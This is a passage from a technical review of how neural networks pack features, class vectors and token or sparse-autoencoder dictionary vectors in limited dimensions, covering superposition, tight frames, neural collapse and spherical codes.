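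The columns must be chosen at random, or at least irregularly. In the usual ordering of a Hadamard matrix, keeping every other column makes the rows coincide in pairs, so every feature shares its direction with another. The result is still a tight frame that reaches the bound on σ², but the Gaussian theory fails because all of each feature's interference comes from a single overlap of 1. The match in loss therefore shows only that many irregular tight frames are about equally good.

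The theory also predicts how fast the loss falls. When d/n is much smaller than p, the loss per feature stays near p/3, the loss from ignoring the feature. When d/n is much larger than p, the loss is of order p²n/d, up to a logarithmic factor. Cowsik and colleagues prove that no other function applied to each output separately can improve on this rate, because the noise destroys information about the feature's strength. As long as interference is Gaussian, a better packing cannot improve the rate either, since σ² is already at its minimum.

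### Dropping features when space is short

Cowsik and colleagues assumed that the model represents every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that this assumption fails when the model is too narrow. They trained models on data with 10,000 equally common features, 50 of them active on average, and strengths between 0 and 2. In narrow models the feature vectors split into one group with lengths of order 1 and another with lengths near zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished the features. In wide models all the vectors had nearly the same length.

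Guo and colleagues count the represented features with the ratio (Σ‖Wᵢ‖²)²/Σ‖Wᵢ‖⁴, which equals r when r vectors have equal length and the rest are zero. The count rose continuously with width until it reached 10,000, and models with 350 or more dimensions represented every feature. A 350-dimensional model therefore holds about 29 features per dimension, far more than any of the small geometric figures from the 400-feature experiment, where the square antiprism held the most at 2.67.

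The transition comes from a trade-off. Ignoring a feature costs about (4/3)p, whatever the width. Representing it exposes its output to interference and adds interference to every other represented feature, and both effects shrink as the model gets wider. To calculate the balance, Guo and colleagues treat the r represented vectors as if they were nearly random. They assume Gaussian interference with a variance proportional to (r − d)/(d(r − 1)), the lowest possible mean squared overlap, and then choose the r with the lowest loss. For these strengths and very sparse inputs, the critical width is approximately

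d* ≈ s log(n/s),

where s is the average number of active features. With s = 50 and n = 10,000 this gives 265 dimensions, somewhat below the trained value. The full numerical version of the model follows the measured transition more closely. Well above the critical width, the loss per feature is approximately (2/3)(s²/(nd)) log(n/s).

Guo and colleagues also trained two restricted models to see what the directions contribute. The first kept all the vectors the same length but let their directions change. Above the critical width, its loss was very close to that of the ordinary model. At every setting tested, the variance of its overlaps reached the minimum and their average was −1/(n − 1), the value for vectors that add up to zero, so training does find nearly tight frames. The second model kept the directions at their random starting values and trained only one common length and one common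 bias. Its loss followed the same trend with width. At 350 dimensions, perfect tightness lowers the variance of the interference by only 3.5%.

Runs with different random seeds gave almost identical losses and numbers of represented features, as one would expect if many near-random arrangements have almost the same loss. In the plane, by contrast, the seed could determine whether the arrangement was a pentagon or a hexagon.

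The trained models did slightly better than the theory predicted, and the difference comes from the signs of the overlaps. Guo and colleagues reconstructed the interference by drawing overlaps at random from a trained model, multiplying them by random strengths and adding them up. In wider models the resulting distribution was lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian of the same variance. Large positive interference gets past the negative bias and the ReLU, so having less of it reduces the loss. The effect depends mainly on d/n and vanishes as d/n goes to zero. It is the clearest sign in these large models that training improves the arrangement in ways the mean squared overlap does not capture.

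The near-random description is less accurate when some features are more common than others. Guo and colleagues found that common features take up more of the available dimensions and suffer less interference, which lowers the total loss. They also found that common features had shorter vectors than rare ones, while Liu and colleagues found that common features had longer vectors. The optimiser Liu and colleagues used pulls vectors towards length 1, which may explain the difference, but their inputs also had fewer active features and often much more uneven frequencies.

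None of the three studies appears to report the largest overlap in a trained model, so it is unknown how close the features come to an optimal packing.

### What a better packing would gain

How much a low worst overlap helps depends on whether the readout must work for every input or only for typical ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse both cases for features that are either 0 or 1. They mainly ask whether the readout identifies the active features, but for typical inputs they also bound the error in its output values.

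Suppose the readout must identify every possible set of up to s active features. An inactive feature can receive as much as the sum of its s largest positive overlaps. An active feature receives 1 from itself but can lose the sum of its s − 1 largest negative overlaps. A fixed bias can separate the two cases only if these sums add up to less than 1.

For an equiangular tight frame with coherence μ and more than d + 1 vectors, this guarantees ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋ active features, or about √d/2 when there are many more features than dimensions. For vectors with random Gaussian entries, the proven guarantee is of order √(d/log n). The logarithm appears because a random vector's largest overlaps are much bigger than its typical ones. An equiangular frame therefore gains a factor of order √(log n), which is about 3 for 10,000 features.

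The gain can be substantial. With 1,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions, some vectors have two positive overlaps and one negative overlap whose sizes add up to more than 1, so the readout fails for some pairs of active features. With the 1,000 Kerdock vectors, it handles every set of four, because 4/8 + 3/8 is less than 1.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the difference between guaranteed and actual performance with an equiangular tight frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions. Its coherence is 1/7, so three active features can always be identified, because an inactive feature receives at most 3/7 and an active one keeps at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. With four active features, an inactive feature can receive 4/7 and an active one can drop to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, and then no bias can tell them apart. Yet in an example they plot with six active features, a bias of −6/7 identifies all six.

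That example is favourable. With six active features, an inactive feature receives at most 6/7, so this bias never causes a false alarm. An active feature must receive more than 6/7, which requires positive overlaps with at least three of the other five. The vectors in this frame sum to zero, so each has 21 positive and 28 negative overlaps. If the signs within a set of six were independent, only about one set in fifty would succeed with this bias. A less negative bias would detect more sets but risk false alarms.

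A tight frame does not need to be equiangular for typical inputs, as the guarantee of nearly d/log n active features shows. In a Gaussian estimate with 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions and a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, the readout identifies all the active features in nine out of ten inputs when about 14 are active. Lowering the mean squared overlap to its minimum raises the number of active features only slightly, to about 15, at the same success rate.

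The theorem itself is much more cautious. For a tight frame of unit vectors and a failure probability of ε, it covers an expected number of active features up to

d(1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6).

With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 if the coherence is at the Welch bound of 0.030. If the coherence is 0.18, the value for random directions, it is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee. The d/log n rate therefore describes very large models, and at the size of current toy models the constants matter as much as the rate.

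The best packing for identifying active features can be the wrong one for reconstructing their strengths. Fifty features in 25 dimensions could instead form 25 perpendicular opposite pairs. The pairs and the equiangular frame are both tight and have the same mean squared overlap. If the features are binary, the two members of a pair cancel when both are active, so the pairs guarantee identification of only one active feature, while the frame guarantees it for up to three. However, with unit vectors and zero bias, the pairs reconstruct any single active feature perfectly, while the equiangular frame does not because many of its overlaps are positive.

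Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this handicap is general. In any real equiangular tight frame with more than d + 1 vectors, every vector, with at most one exception, has a fairly even balance of positive and negative overlaps. The ReLU's tolerance for negative interference therefore helps such a frame little.

### When small figures give way

In a tight frame of unit vectors, each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to n/d − 1, whether the features form small blocks or spread over the whole space. In small blocks, this total comes from a few large overlaps, while in a near-random arrangement it comes from thousands of small ones. The better arrangement depends on how many features there are per dimension and how many are active at once.

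At two features per dimension, opposite pairs put the whole total into a single overlap of −1. With strengths between 0 and 2, their loss per feature is (2/3)p². The approximation by Guo and colleagues for a near-random arrangement gives

(2/3)p²(n/d − 1) log(1/p),

which is larger by a factor of log(1/p) when n = 2d. If each feature is active 0.5% of the time, that factor is about 5. Even with 10,000 features, then, 5,000 perpendicular pairs would be much better than a near-random arrangement in 5,000 dimensions.

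With more features per dimension, the advantage disappears. Suppose a model uses some dimensions for pairs and places the remaining features near-randomly in the others. By the same formula, this mixture has a lower loss than a near-random arrangement of all the features only if there are fewer than about 3.3 features per dimension. Above that, crowding the remaining features adds more loss than the pairs remove. The small figures that Elhage and colleagues identified are all below this limit, with between 1.33 and 2.67 features per dimension. The limit is a rough estimate because it leaves out pentagons and larger codes, which could change it.

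The number of active features determines how much individual overlaps matter. When only one feature is active, reducing the largest positive overlaps lowers the loss, as it did for the antiprism with a negative bias. This may be why training evened out the overlaps in Liu and colleagues' models, whose inputs had one active feature on average. When fifty features are active, their contributions add up to nearly the same Gaussian whether the individual overlaps are all equal in size or vary at random. The fourth moment of the sum is within 2% of a Gaussian's in both cases. The loss then depends almost entirely on the variance of the sum, so separating the closest pairs would lower it very little.

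It is less clear whether large models learn the pairs when these would be best. Guo and colleagues measured lopsided interference in wider models, which is a shift towards pairs, the extreme case with no positive overlaps. But Cowsik and colleagues found that their hand-built frame, which has no pairs, matched the trained loss over the whole range of widths they plotted. At two features per dimension and p = 4.5%, with strengths between 0 and 1, pairs would have a loss of about 0.0003 per feature and a near-random arrangement about 0.001. Both are small compared with the 0.015 at the start of the curve, so the difference could easily be too small to see in a plot of the whole curve.

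## Class vectors when classes outnumber dimensions

Nobody has measured how close large toy models come to an optimal packing. Classifiers are easier to judge because in some cases mathematicians can prove which arrangement minimises the loss and compare trained networks with it. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector for each of its n classes. The network takes the inner product of each weight vector with the input's activation vector and chooses the class with the highest result. These weight vectors share d dimensions, much as features in superposition do.

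### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, using three types of network. They kept training after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage because it rewards confidence as well as correctness. Four changes then happened together, and they named the combination neural collapse:

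- The activation vectors of all training images in a class moved towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, approached a regular simplex, in which every pair has an overlap of −1/(n − 1).
- Each weight vector turned towards its own class mean.
- The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the input's activation vector.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) shows that the average overlap between class means is not, on its own, evidence of a simplex. Class means measured from their own average add up to zero, so if n class means also have equal lengths, their average overlap is exactly −1/(n − 1) however they are arranged. Abrahao withdrew some earlier claims of simplex geometry for this reason. The objection does not undermine Papyan and colleagues' case for a simplex, because they also found that the angles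 between pairs of class means became more equal during training.

A regular simplex of n points needs n − 1 dimensions, so this result covers at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions. Even for those cases, the result describes a limit, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training does not enforce it in practice.

### Why the simplex is optimal

Most of the theory uses the unconstrained-features model. It leaves out the network and treats the activation vector h of every training example as a free variable, on the assumption that a large enough network could send any input anywhere. Suppose all classes have the same number of examples and all vectors have length 1. The cross-entropy loss for an example of class k is then

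log(1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(−(wₖ − wⱼ)·h/τ)),

where wₖ is the weight vector of class k and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. The quantity (wₖ − wⱼ)·h is the example's margin over class j.

A short proof that the simplex is optimal can be adapted from *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026). The exponential function is convex, so for a given average margin, an example's loss is lowest when its margins over all the other classes are equal. This minimum loss is a convex, decreasing function of the average margin, so the total loss is lowest when every example has the same average margin and that margin is as large as possible.

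An example's average margin is (n/(n − 1))(wₖ − w̄)·h, where w̄ is the mean of all the weight vectors. Averaged over the examples, this is at most n/(n − 1), with equality only if w̄ = 0 and every h equals the weight vector of its class. If the margins are also equal, then 1 − wₖ·wⱼ = n/(n − 1), so every overlap wₖ·wⱼ is −1/(n − 1). The weight vectors therefore form a regular simplex, with all the examples of each class at one vertex.

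The unconstrained-features model ignores any similarity between inputs. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 inputs with eight labels. Each label combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, but the loss treated the eight labels as unrelated. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape nevertheless had similar activation vectors. This structure later faded, and the larger models moved towards the simplex over 10,000 passes through the data. The unconstrained-features model can therefore predict how the vectors are arranged at the end of training but miss the structure that appears earlier.

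### The softmax code

With more than d + 1 classes, no arrangement can give every pair an overlap of −1/(n − 1). *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) solves this case in the zero-temperature limit. Each example's loss then depends only on its smallest margin, and the overall loss depends only on the example where that margin is smallest.

For fixed weight vectors, the best activation vector h for class k maximises the smallest margin. This maximum is the distance from wₖ to the convex hull of the other weight vectors, which is the smallest convex region containing them all. The best h points from the nearest point of that hull towards wₖ. The optimal weight vectors therefore maximise the smallest of these n distances, and Jiang and colleagues call such a set of weight vectors a softmax code.

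An optimal spherical code maximises the distance between its two closest points, while a softmax code maximises the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others. The two problems are the same when every activation vector equals its class's weight vector, because the smallest margin is then 1 minus the largest overlap. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two codes coincide in the plane, where both are regular polygons, and for up to d + 1 classes, where both are simplices. They conjecture that the two always coincide.

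Alcala and colleagues extended the proof to every n from d + 2 to 2d. In that range, a set of unit vectors is a softmax code exactly when no two of them form an acute angle, which is also the condition for an optimal spherical code. The conjecture remains open for more than 2d classes in three or more dimensions, which includes nearly all the cases that matter for large vocabularies.

The theorem that each class collapses to a point has an exception for "rattlers", which are classes whose weight vector is further from the convex hull of the others than the minimum such distance across classes. A rattler's examples can vary somewhat without affecting the worst margin. Softmax codes have been proven to have no rattlers in some cases, but they might have them in others. Jiang and colleagues count 31 codes with rattlers among 182 spherical codes from Cohn's list that fall outside the proven cases.

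### Choosing between equally good codes

With between d + 2 and 2d classes, several codes can be optimal, and the temperature determines which of them has the lowest loss. With six classes in four dimensions, for example, one optimal code is two triangles in perpendicular planes, and another is a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite points. Alcala and colleagues prove that cross-entropy is lower for the tetrahedron and pair at low temperatures and for the triangles at high ones. By their formula, the switch occurs at τ ≈ 0.51.

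At low temperatures the loss comes mainly from the pairs of classes with the largest overlap, which here are the perpendicular ones. The two triangles have nine such pairs, while the tetrahedron and pair have eight and a loss about 9% lower at τ = 0.1. Yet only the triangles form a tight frame, which spreads energy evenly over the dimensions. Training a classifier at a typical low temperature therefore doesn't favor an even spread, even when one is possible without increasing the largest overlap.

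The theorem compares only optimal codes whose activation vectors equal the weights. At temperatures above zero, some other arrangement might have a lower loss than any of them.

### How near trained classifiers come

Jiang and colleagues trained three types of image classifier with unit-length activations and weights. They used 100 and 200 classes of everyday images in ten dimensions, with τ = 0.1, and the faces of 10,000 people in 512 dimensions, with τ = 0.02. In each case, activations from the same class moved closer together, the weights aligned with the class means, and the smallest hull distance rose towards the best value found by numerical search. They plot these results but don't state the remaining gap to that value, which could itself be below the true optimum.

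The face experiment is a weak test of packing because random directions in 512 dimensions are already well separated. Among 10,000 of them, the largest overlap is typically about 0.24, so every hull distance is at least 0.76, and no arrangement of so many vectors can reach 1. Training has more room to make a difference in ten dimensions, where a hundred random directions typically include a pair with an overlap of about 0.88, which keeps the smallest hull distance below about 0.5.

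Normalisation and temperature both affected the result. In the face experiment, lower temperatures gave larger hull distances. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the unit-length constraint with weight decay, the class vectors for 30 classes in a plane had unequal lengths and uneven spacing. The same happened when they optimised free vectors without a network, so limited network capacity was not the cause.

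Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, prove that gradient descent on free vectors can still reach an optimal arrangement if the weight decay tends to zero. The vectors then grow without limit, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to zero. They call the result a Grassmannian frame, which they define by the largest absolute overlap. However, the arrangement in their theorem minimises the largest signed overlap, which makes it a spherical code. For four vectors in a plane, for example, the square is the best spherical code but not a Grassmannian frame.

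An optimal code does not determine which class goes to which point. Jiang and colleagues trained a two-dimensional classifier on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, for which the optimal code is a square. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up at neighbouring corners. When they fixed the weights so that cats and dogs were at opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments. With six classes, the gap between the best and worst of three assignments was 5.58 percentage points. All the assignments have the same set of angles, so the quality of the packing cannot explain these differences.

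### Unbalanced classes and language models

The proofs for balanced data do not carry over to classes of different sizes. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reviews what is known. If there are only two class sizes and the ratio between them exceeds a finite threshold, the loss is lowest when the weight vectors of all the small classes merge into one. The largest overlap at this minimum is 1, the worst possible value. Fang and colleagues discovered this effect, called minority collapse, in 2021, and Hong and Ling found the exact threshold in 2024.

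The examples of each class still tend to gather at one point, but the lengths and angles of the class vectors depend on the number of examples in each class. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026) adds that the weights may no longer align with the class means.

Language models are classifiers whose classes are the possible next tokens. They violate most of the conditions for neural collapse, because tokens differ widely in frequency, the same context can have several correct continuations, and training usually stops long before the loss is near zero. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on simple stories. The models had 29,233 token classes and between 64 and 1,024 dimensions. For each token, Wu and Papyan averaged the activation vectors of all the contexts that came before it.

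As the models grew, the average overlap between these class means fell to a plateau of about 0.001, but the overlaps became more variable relative to their average, so the class means moved away from equal angles. Wu and Papyan suggest that interference was becoming concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. A measure based on the logarithm of the distances became more uniform with scale, which indicates a more even spread, and it better predicted performance on new text. The class means did not align with the weights. Neither the variation in overlaps nor the log-distance measure gives the distance to an optimal code.

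Abrahao found no collapse of individual classes in 14 pretrained language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Variation among contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance in their activations, except in one unusual model, where it made up 69%. Abrahao argues that this variation holds information about the context, and proves a simplified version for categories of two tokens. If the choice between the two tokens depends on the context, the activation vectors must vary by at least a certain amount. More training would not remove this variation, so the unconstrained-features optimum is probably the wrong target for these models.

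### Contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, a network learns to give matching items similar vectors and other items dissimilar ones. A match can be an image and its caption, or two altered copies of one image. In effect, every training example is its own class, so there can be far more classes than dimensions. The image-and-text model SigLIP2 represents about 10 billion training pairs in about 1,000 dimensions.

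*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) describes the ideal outcome for InfoNCE, a common loss. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known results. When there are fewer items than dimensions, the best vectors form a simplex. When the number of items goes to infinity at a fixed temperature, matching vectors coincide and the items spread uniformly over the sphere. This uniformity concerns the overall distribution, so a few items can still be very close together.

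Bangachev and colleagues study the range between these extremes, using the loss of the SigLIP models, which learn their temperature and a bias during training. This loss can approach zero exactly when every matching pair has a larger inner product than every mismatched pair. The bias can then be set between the two groups of inner products, and lowering the temperature shrinks every error toward zero. If each image shares a vector with its caption, any set of distinct vectors meets the condition, however close two of them are, so the best possible loss does not require an optimal spherical code.

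A SigLIP model came close to meeting the condition for zero loss on ImageNet images. However, in all eight SigLIP models that Bangachev and colleagues tested, a flat boundary perfectly separated the image vectors from the text vectors. At least one of the two sets therefore lies within a hemisphere, so it is far from uniform over the whole sphere.

### Hyperspherical energy

Some training methods directly reward evenly spread vectors by adding a repulsion energy to the loss. *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy* (2018) scales the weight vectors of a layer's neurons to length 1 and applies a generalised Thomson energy to them. Lin, Liu and colleagues found in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) that minimising this energy directly becomes difficult in high dimensions, so they minimised it after projecting the vectors into fewer dimensions.

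*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that class means minimise such an energy in general. It proves that the energy is lowest for a simplex when there are at most d + 1 classes, and for d mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors when there are 2d. As the number of classes grows, the minimisers approach a uniform distribution. The paper also introduces a loss that spreads the classes apart while pulling the examples of each class together.

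For ten classes of handwritten digits in two dimensions, a regular decagon gives the minimum energy, an average of 0.917 per pair when energy is one divided by the squared distance. The trained network's final average closely matched this value. This is good evidence that the class vectors were spaced nearly optimally, because uneven spacing in the plane raises the average noticeably.

The same measurement is almost uninformative in higher dimensions. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers with 100 classes in 64 and 128 dimensions and found that the energy of the weight vectors was close to its minimum from the start. Random directions in 64 dimensions have an expected energy of 0.508 per pair, and the minimum for 100 unit vectors is at least 0.495 in any number of dimensions. Training could therefore lower the average by less than 3%, regardless of how far apart it moved the closest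 pairs.

### Why classes differ from features in superposition

Each image in these datasets belongs to one class, so interference from several classes never adds up. Opposite pairs of vectors are therefore ideal for 2d classes in d dimensions, since the two members of a pair can't cancel each other the way binary features can. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the equiangular frames found in heavily trained classifiers, but their own problem is harder because one matrix must work for all, or nearly all, sparse combinations of features.

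The activation vectors are also less constrained in a classifier than in the toy model. A classifier's earlier layers can learn to put each example wherever the loss is lowest, even at a point that no weight vector occupies. In the toy model, the hidden vector is always Wx, so moving one feature's direction changes the hidden vector of every input that contains that feature.

Large polygons of features are suboptimal in the toy model because it must reproduce weak activations. A classifier with unit-length activations has no weak activations to preserve, so in the limit of zero temperature the regular polygon is optimal for any number of classes in a plane.

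## Token vectors and learned dictionaries in real models

The class vectors of a classifier are easy to inspect because each belongs to a known class. The comparable vectors in a language model are the rows of its output head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model's other features are hidden in its activations, and researchers usually estimate them with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. Related token vectors often lie much closer together than an optimal code would allow, and so do related autoencoder directions. Some of this closeness is probably useful to the model, and some of it comes from the autoencoder.

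### The 1/d law in output heads

Liu and colleagues measured the output heads of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They scaled every row to length 1 and calculated the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, as it had in their toy models, although the data were noisy and the team did not fit a line to them.

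This fits superposition, since the vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, the widest model has 9,216 dimensions, and no row has zero length.

The law is not evidence of good packing, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, and a perfect tight frame of that size would have a mean squared overlap only 1.5% below the random value. For the widest OPT model, the gap is 18%. These gaps are small compared with the 18-fold fall in 1/d from the narrowest model to the widest, so a rough match to the law cannot distinguish random vectors from a tight frame. The slope also does not show that the vectors use all the dimensions, because vectors spread evenly over half of them would have a mean squared overlap of about 2/d, which falls just as fast.

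Liu and colleagues calculated only the mean and variance of the absolute overlaps, so the largest overlaps in these heads remain unknown. Among 50,257 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.22, while the Welch bound is 0.036. Even much closer pairs would barely change the averages. If every token vector had an overlap of 0.7 with five others, the mean squared overlap would rise by less than 4%.

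They also argue that the loss depends on the average. When they expand the cross-entropy loss for small overlaps, the part that depends on width is proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps. The measured losses, minus a constant for each model family and dataset, fell as about 1/d^0.91, close to the predicted 1/d. If the argument is right, separating the closest pairs does little to reduce the loss. But the expansion is least reliable for those pairs, because the loss contains an exponential of each overlap, which grows much faster than the square.

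### Shared directions and close relatives

Token vectors can differ from random directions by sharing a component. As *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts, Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that trained word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few other strong components, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent language models and found this unevenness about 60 times stronger in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, than in the next most uneven model.

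A common component raises the average overlap between vectors, and if that average is c, the mean squared overlap is at least c². An average of 0.1 gives a minimum of 0.01 at any width, which is about forty times 1/d when d is 4,096. Output heads that closely follow the 1/d law therefore cannot have a strong common component. Such a component would not affect their predictions, though, because adding the same vector to every row changes all the tokens' scores by the same amount.

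The effect is extreme in text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) fed each vocabulary token to such models as a separate text. The average overlap was 0.79 for gte-small and 0.51 for jina-embeddings-v3, whereas evenly spread directions would average about zero. These vectors are computed from a text, so the numbers do not apply to output heads.

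Tokens with related meanings also tend to be neighbours. *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that, in a version of the language model BERT, the closest tokens to "electricity" were "electrical", "electrified", "electrically" and "electrification". The same analysis built clusters from each token's three nearest neighbours, but 11,601 tokens remained on their own. Even words with opposite meanings are often close. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) explains that "hot" and "cold", for example, are close because both concern temperature.

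Shared usage explains at least some of this. *Probability Signature* (2025) examined a group of tokens, "/a", "/b", "/c" and so on, that mostly came before the same few symbols in the training data. Their vectors had high overlaps with each other, except for "/e", which never occurred in the data. This exception suggests that the other vectors overlapped because the tokens were used similarly, not because they were spelled similarly.

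Training similarly pulls together the output head's rows for tokens that can follow the same contexts. Each training step moves a token's row along the current activation vector, in proportion to the gap between the correct probability and the predicted one, so these tokens receive similar updates. Liu and colleagues give the example of "cats" and "dogs", which can both follow "I like". This mechanism does not bring class vectors together in an image classifier with one correct label per image.

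### Concepts in a vision model

Tokens are only a rough stand-in for features. A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the activation vectors x of one layer, using an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D:

z = TopK(Ex + b),  x′ = Dz + b′.

TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the error between x and x′. The n columns of D form the dictionary, where n is much larger than d, and each column is a candidate feature direction. Other versions penalise the sum of the strengths in z instead of fixing how many are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this penalty, with one matrix as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder.

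Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) applied the method to DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Their dictionary has 32,000 concepts in 768 dimensions. It describes each image patch with eight concepts and captures over 88% of the variance in the activations. For comparison, they searched numerically for an equally large set of vectors with the lowest possible coherence, which took six hours on a powerful graphics processor. The table adds reference values.

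| 32,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.036 |
| Kerdock code using only 256 of the dimensions | 0.0625 |
| Frame found by Fel and colleagues | 0.0659 |
| Random directions, typical value | 0.21 |
| Learned DINOv2 dictionary | close to 1 |

The numerical frame is much better than random directions but not optimal. In 256 dimensions, Kerdock codes provide 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, or 33,024 lines, with no overlap above 1/16. Any 32,000 of these lines have slightly lower coherence than the numerical frame, even though they leave the other 512 dimensions unused.

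The learned dictionary departs from random directions in the opposite way, because training made its initially random vectors more coherent. Most pairs still overlap only weakly, but a noticeable share of the concepts form tight clusters. The singular values fall off sharply, so the concepts concentrate in some directions and leave others nearly empty. The dictionary therefore spreads energy less evenly than random directions do, which means its mean squared overlap is also higher.

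The dictionary's coherence is close to 1 because some concepts have nearly opposite vectors, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Fel and colleagues count these pairs as a departure from an ideal frame. That is correct if the vectors are treated as lines, but the strengths in z are never negative, so the better comparison is arguably a packing of points, where opposite pairs do no harm. The clusters are a departure under either comparison.

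Fel and colleagues required every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which makes dictionaries more stable between runs. This constraint may have added to the overlaps, because any component shared by all the activations would also appear in every concept vector. The nearly opposite pairs limit how strong this effect can be, because they are possible only if the activations surround the origin or nearly do.

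### Dictionaries from language models

Results for language models are less extreme. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. It measured the overlap between each dictionary vector in layer 12 of the smallest model and that vector's nearest neighbour. The overlaps were well above the value for random directions, about 0.09 in a dictionary of 262,000 vectors, but few were extremely high.

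Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether such overlaps are necessary. They took a dictionary of 65,536 features for the same Gemma model and continued training it on mathematics problems, with a penalty on squared overlaps. They then adapted the language model to work with the new dictionary. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty increased from zero, while accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly. The penalty also made it easier to replace one feature without disturbing others. In one example, they swapped the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model correctly solved the same problem about "Aquaman".

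Miller and colleagues conclude that features do not become nearly perpendicular unless training explicitly encourages it. Their comparison supports this only weakly, since a penalty on overlap should reduce overlap from any starting point. Comparing the features with random directions would be more informative, because random directions already have a mean squared overlap within 4% of the minimum for a dictionary of this size. The accuracy result is stronger evidence that some of the original overlap was not essential, since it shows that a language model can adapt to less overlap without losing accuracy on this task.

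The penalty does not ask for an optimal packing either, because it lowers the sum of squared overlaps and not the largest one.

### How the autoencoder changes the angles

A learned dictionary is an estimate of a model's features, and the angles between its vectors depend on the autoencoder's objective. Signal-processing researchers knew this before anyone applied dictionary learning to language models. *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012) describes a method for speech with a tradeoff between making the codes sparser and bringing the dictionary closer to an equiangular tight frame.

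Sparsity can make dictionary entries overlap when features form a hierarchy. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and both are active whenever a text mentions a dog. A faithful dictionary contains u and v and uses both entries for dogs. A sparser one contains u and (u + v)/√2 and uses only the second entry for dogs. It reconstructs the activations equally well if u and v are equally strong whenever a dog is mentioned, but its entries have an overlap of 0.71. This is called feature absorption, because the "dog" entry includes the "animal" direction and the "animal" entry is no longer used for dogs.

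Duplicates arise when the autoencoder penalises the sum of strengths. Two identical entries with strengths 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same reconstruction and the same penalty as one entry with strength 1, so removing the copy would not lower the loss. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened in a dictionary they trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, where a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 entries had a very close neighbour.

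Several of the Gemma dictionaries contained between 10 and 100 entries whose nearest neighbour had an overlap above 0.97. In the one that Michaud and colleagues investigated, every such neighbour was dead, which means it did not activate once in more than 250 million tokens. The coherence of that dictionary is therefore determined by unused vectors left over from training.

Larger dictionaries also split features into narrower ones. When the data points lie on a circle, an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more entries. With 24 evenly spaced entries, neighbours are 15° apart and have an overlap of 0.97, although the data contain only one continuous feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common feature of this kind took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. They do not know whether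 real dictionaries behave like this.

They found less splitting when the data points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, which they consider more realistic. With such data, the benefit of extra dictionary entries levelled off at about two per dimension, probably one for each end of a set of axes. If the axes are perpendicular, this is the optimal spherical code for 2d points in d dimensions, so an autoencoder can produce an excellent packing even when the data contain no separate features.

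*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on toy data with known features and found that dictionary entries mixed several features when the number of active entries was too high or too low. The average absolute overlap between entries was lowest at the correct number, which suggests a way to choose it. But a dictionary chosen for its low overlap, or trained with a penalty on overlap, is not independent evidence about how the model arranges its features. *C²R* (2026) adds that a uniform overlap penalty can destroy rare features too early, and proposes one that depends on how strongly the entries are active.

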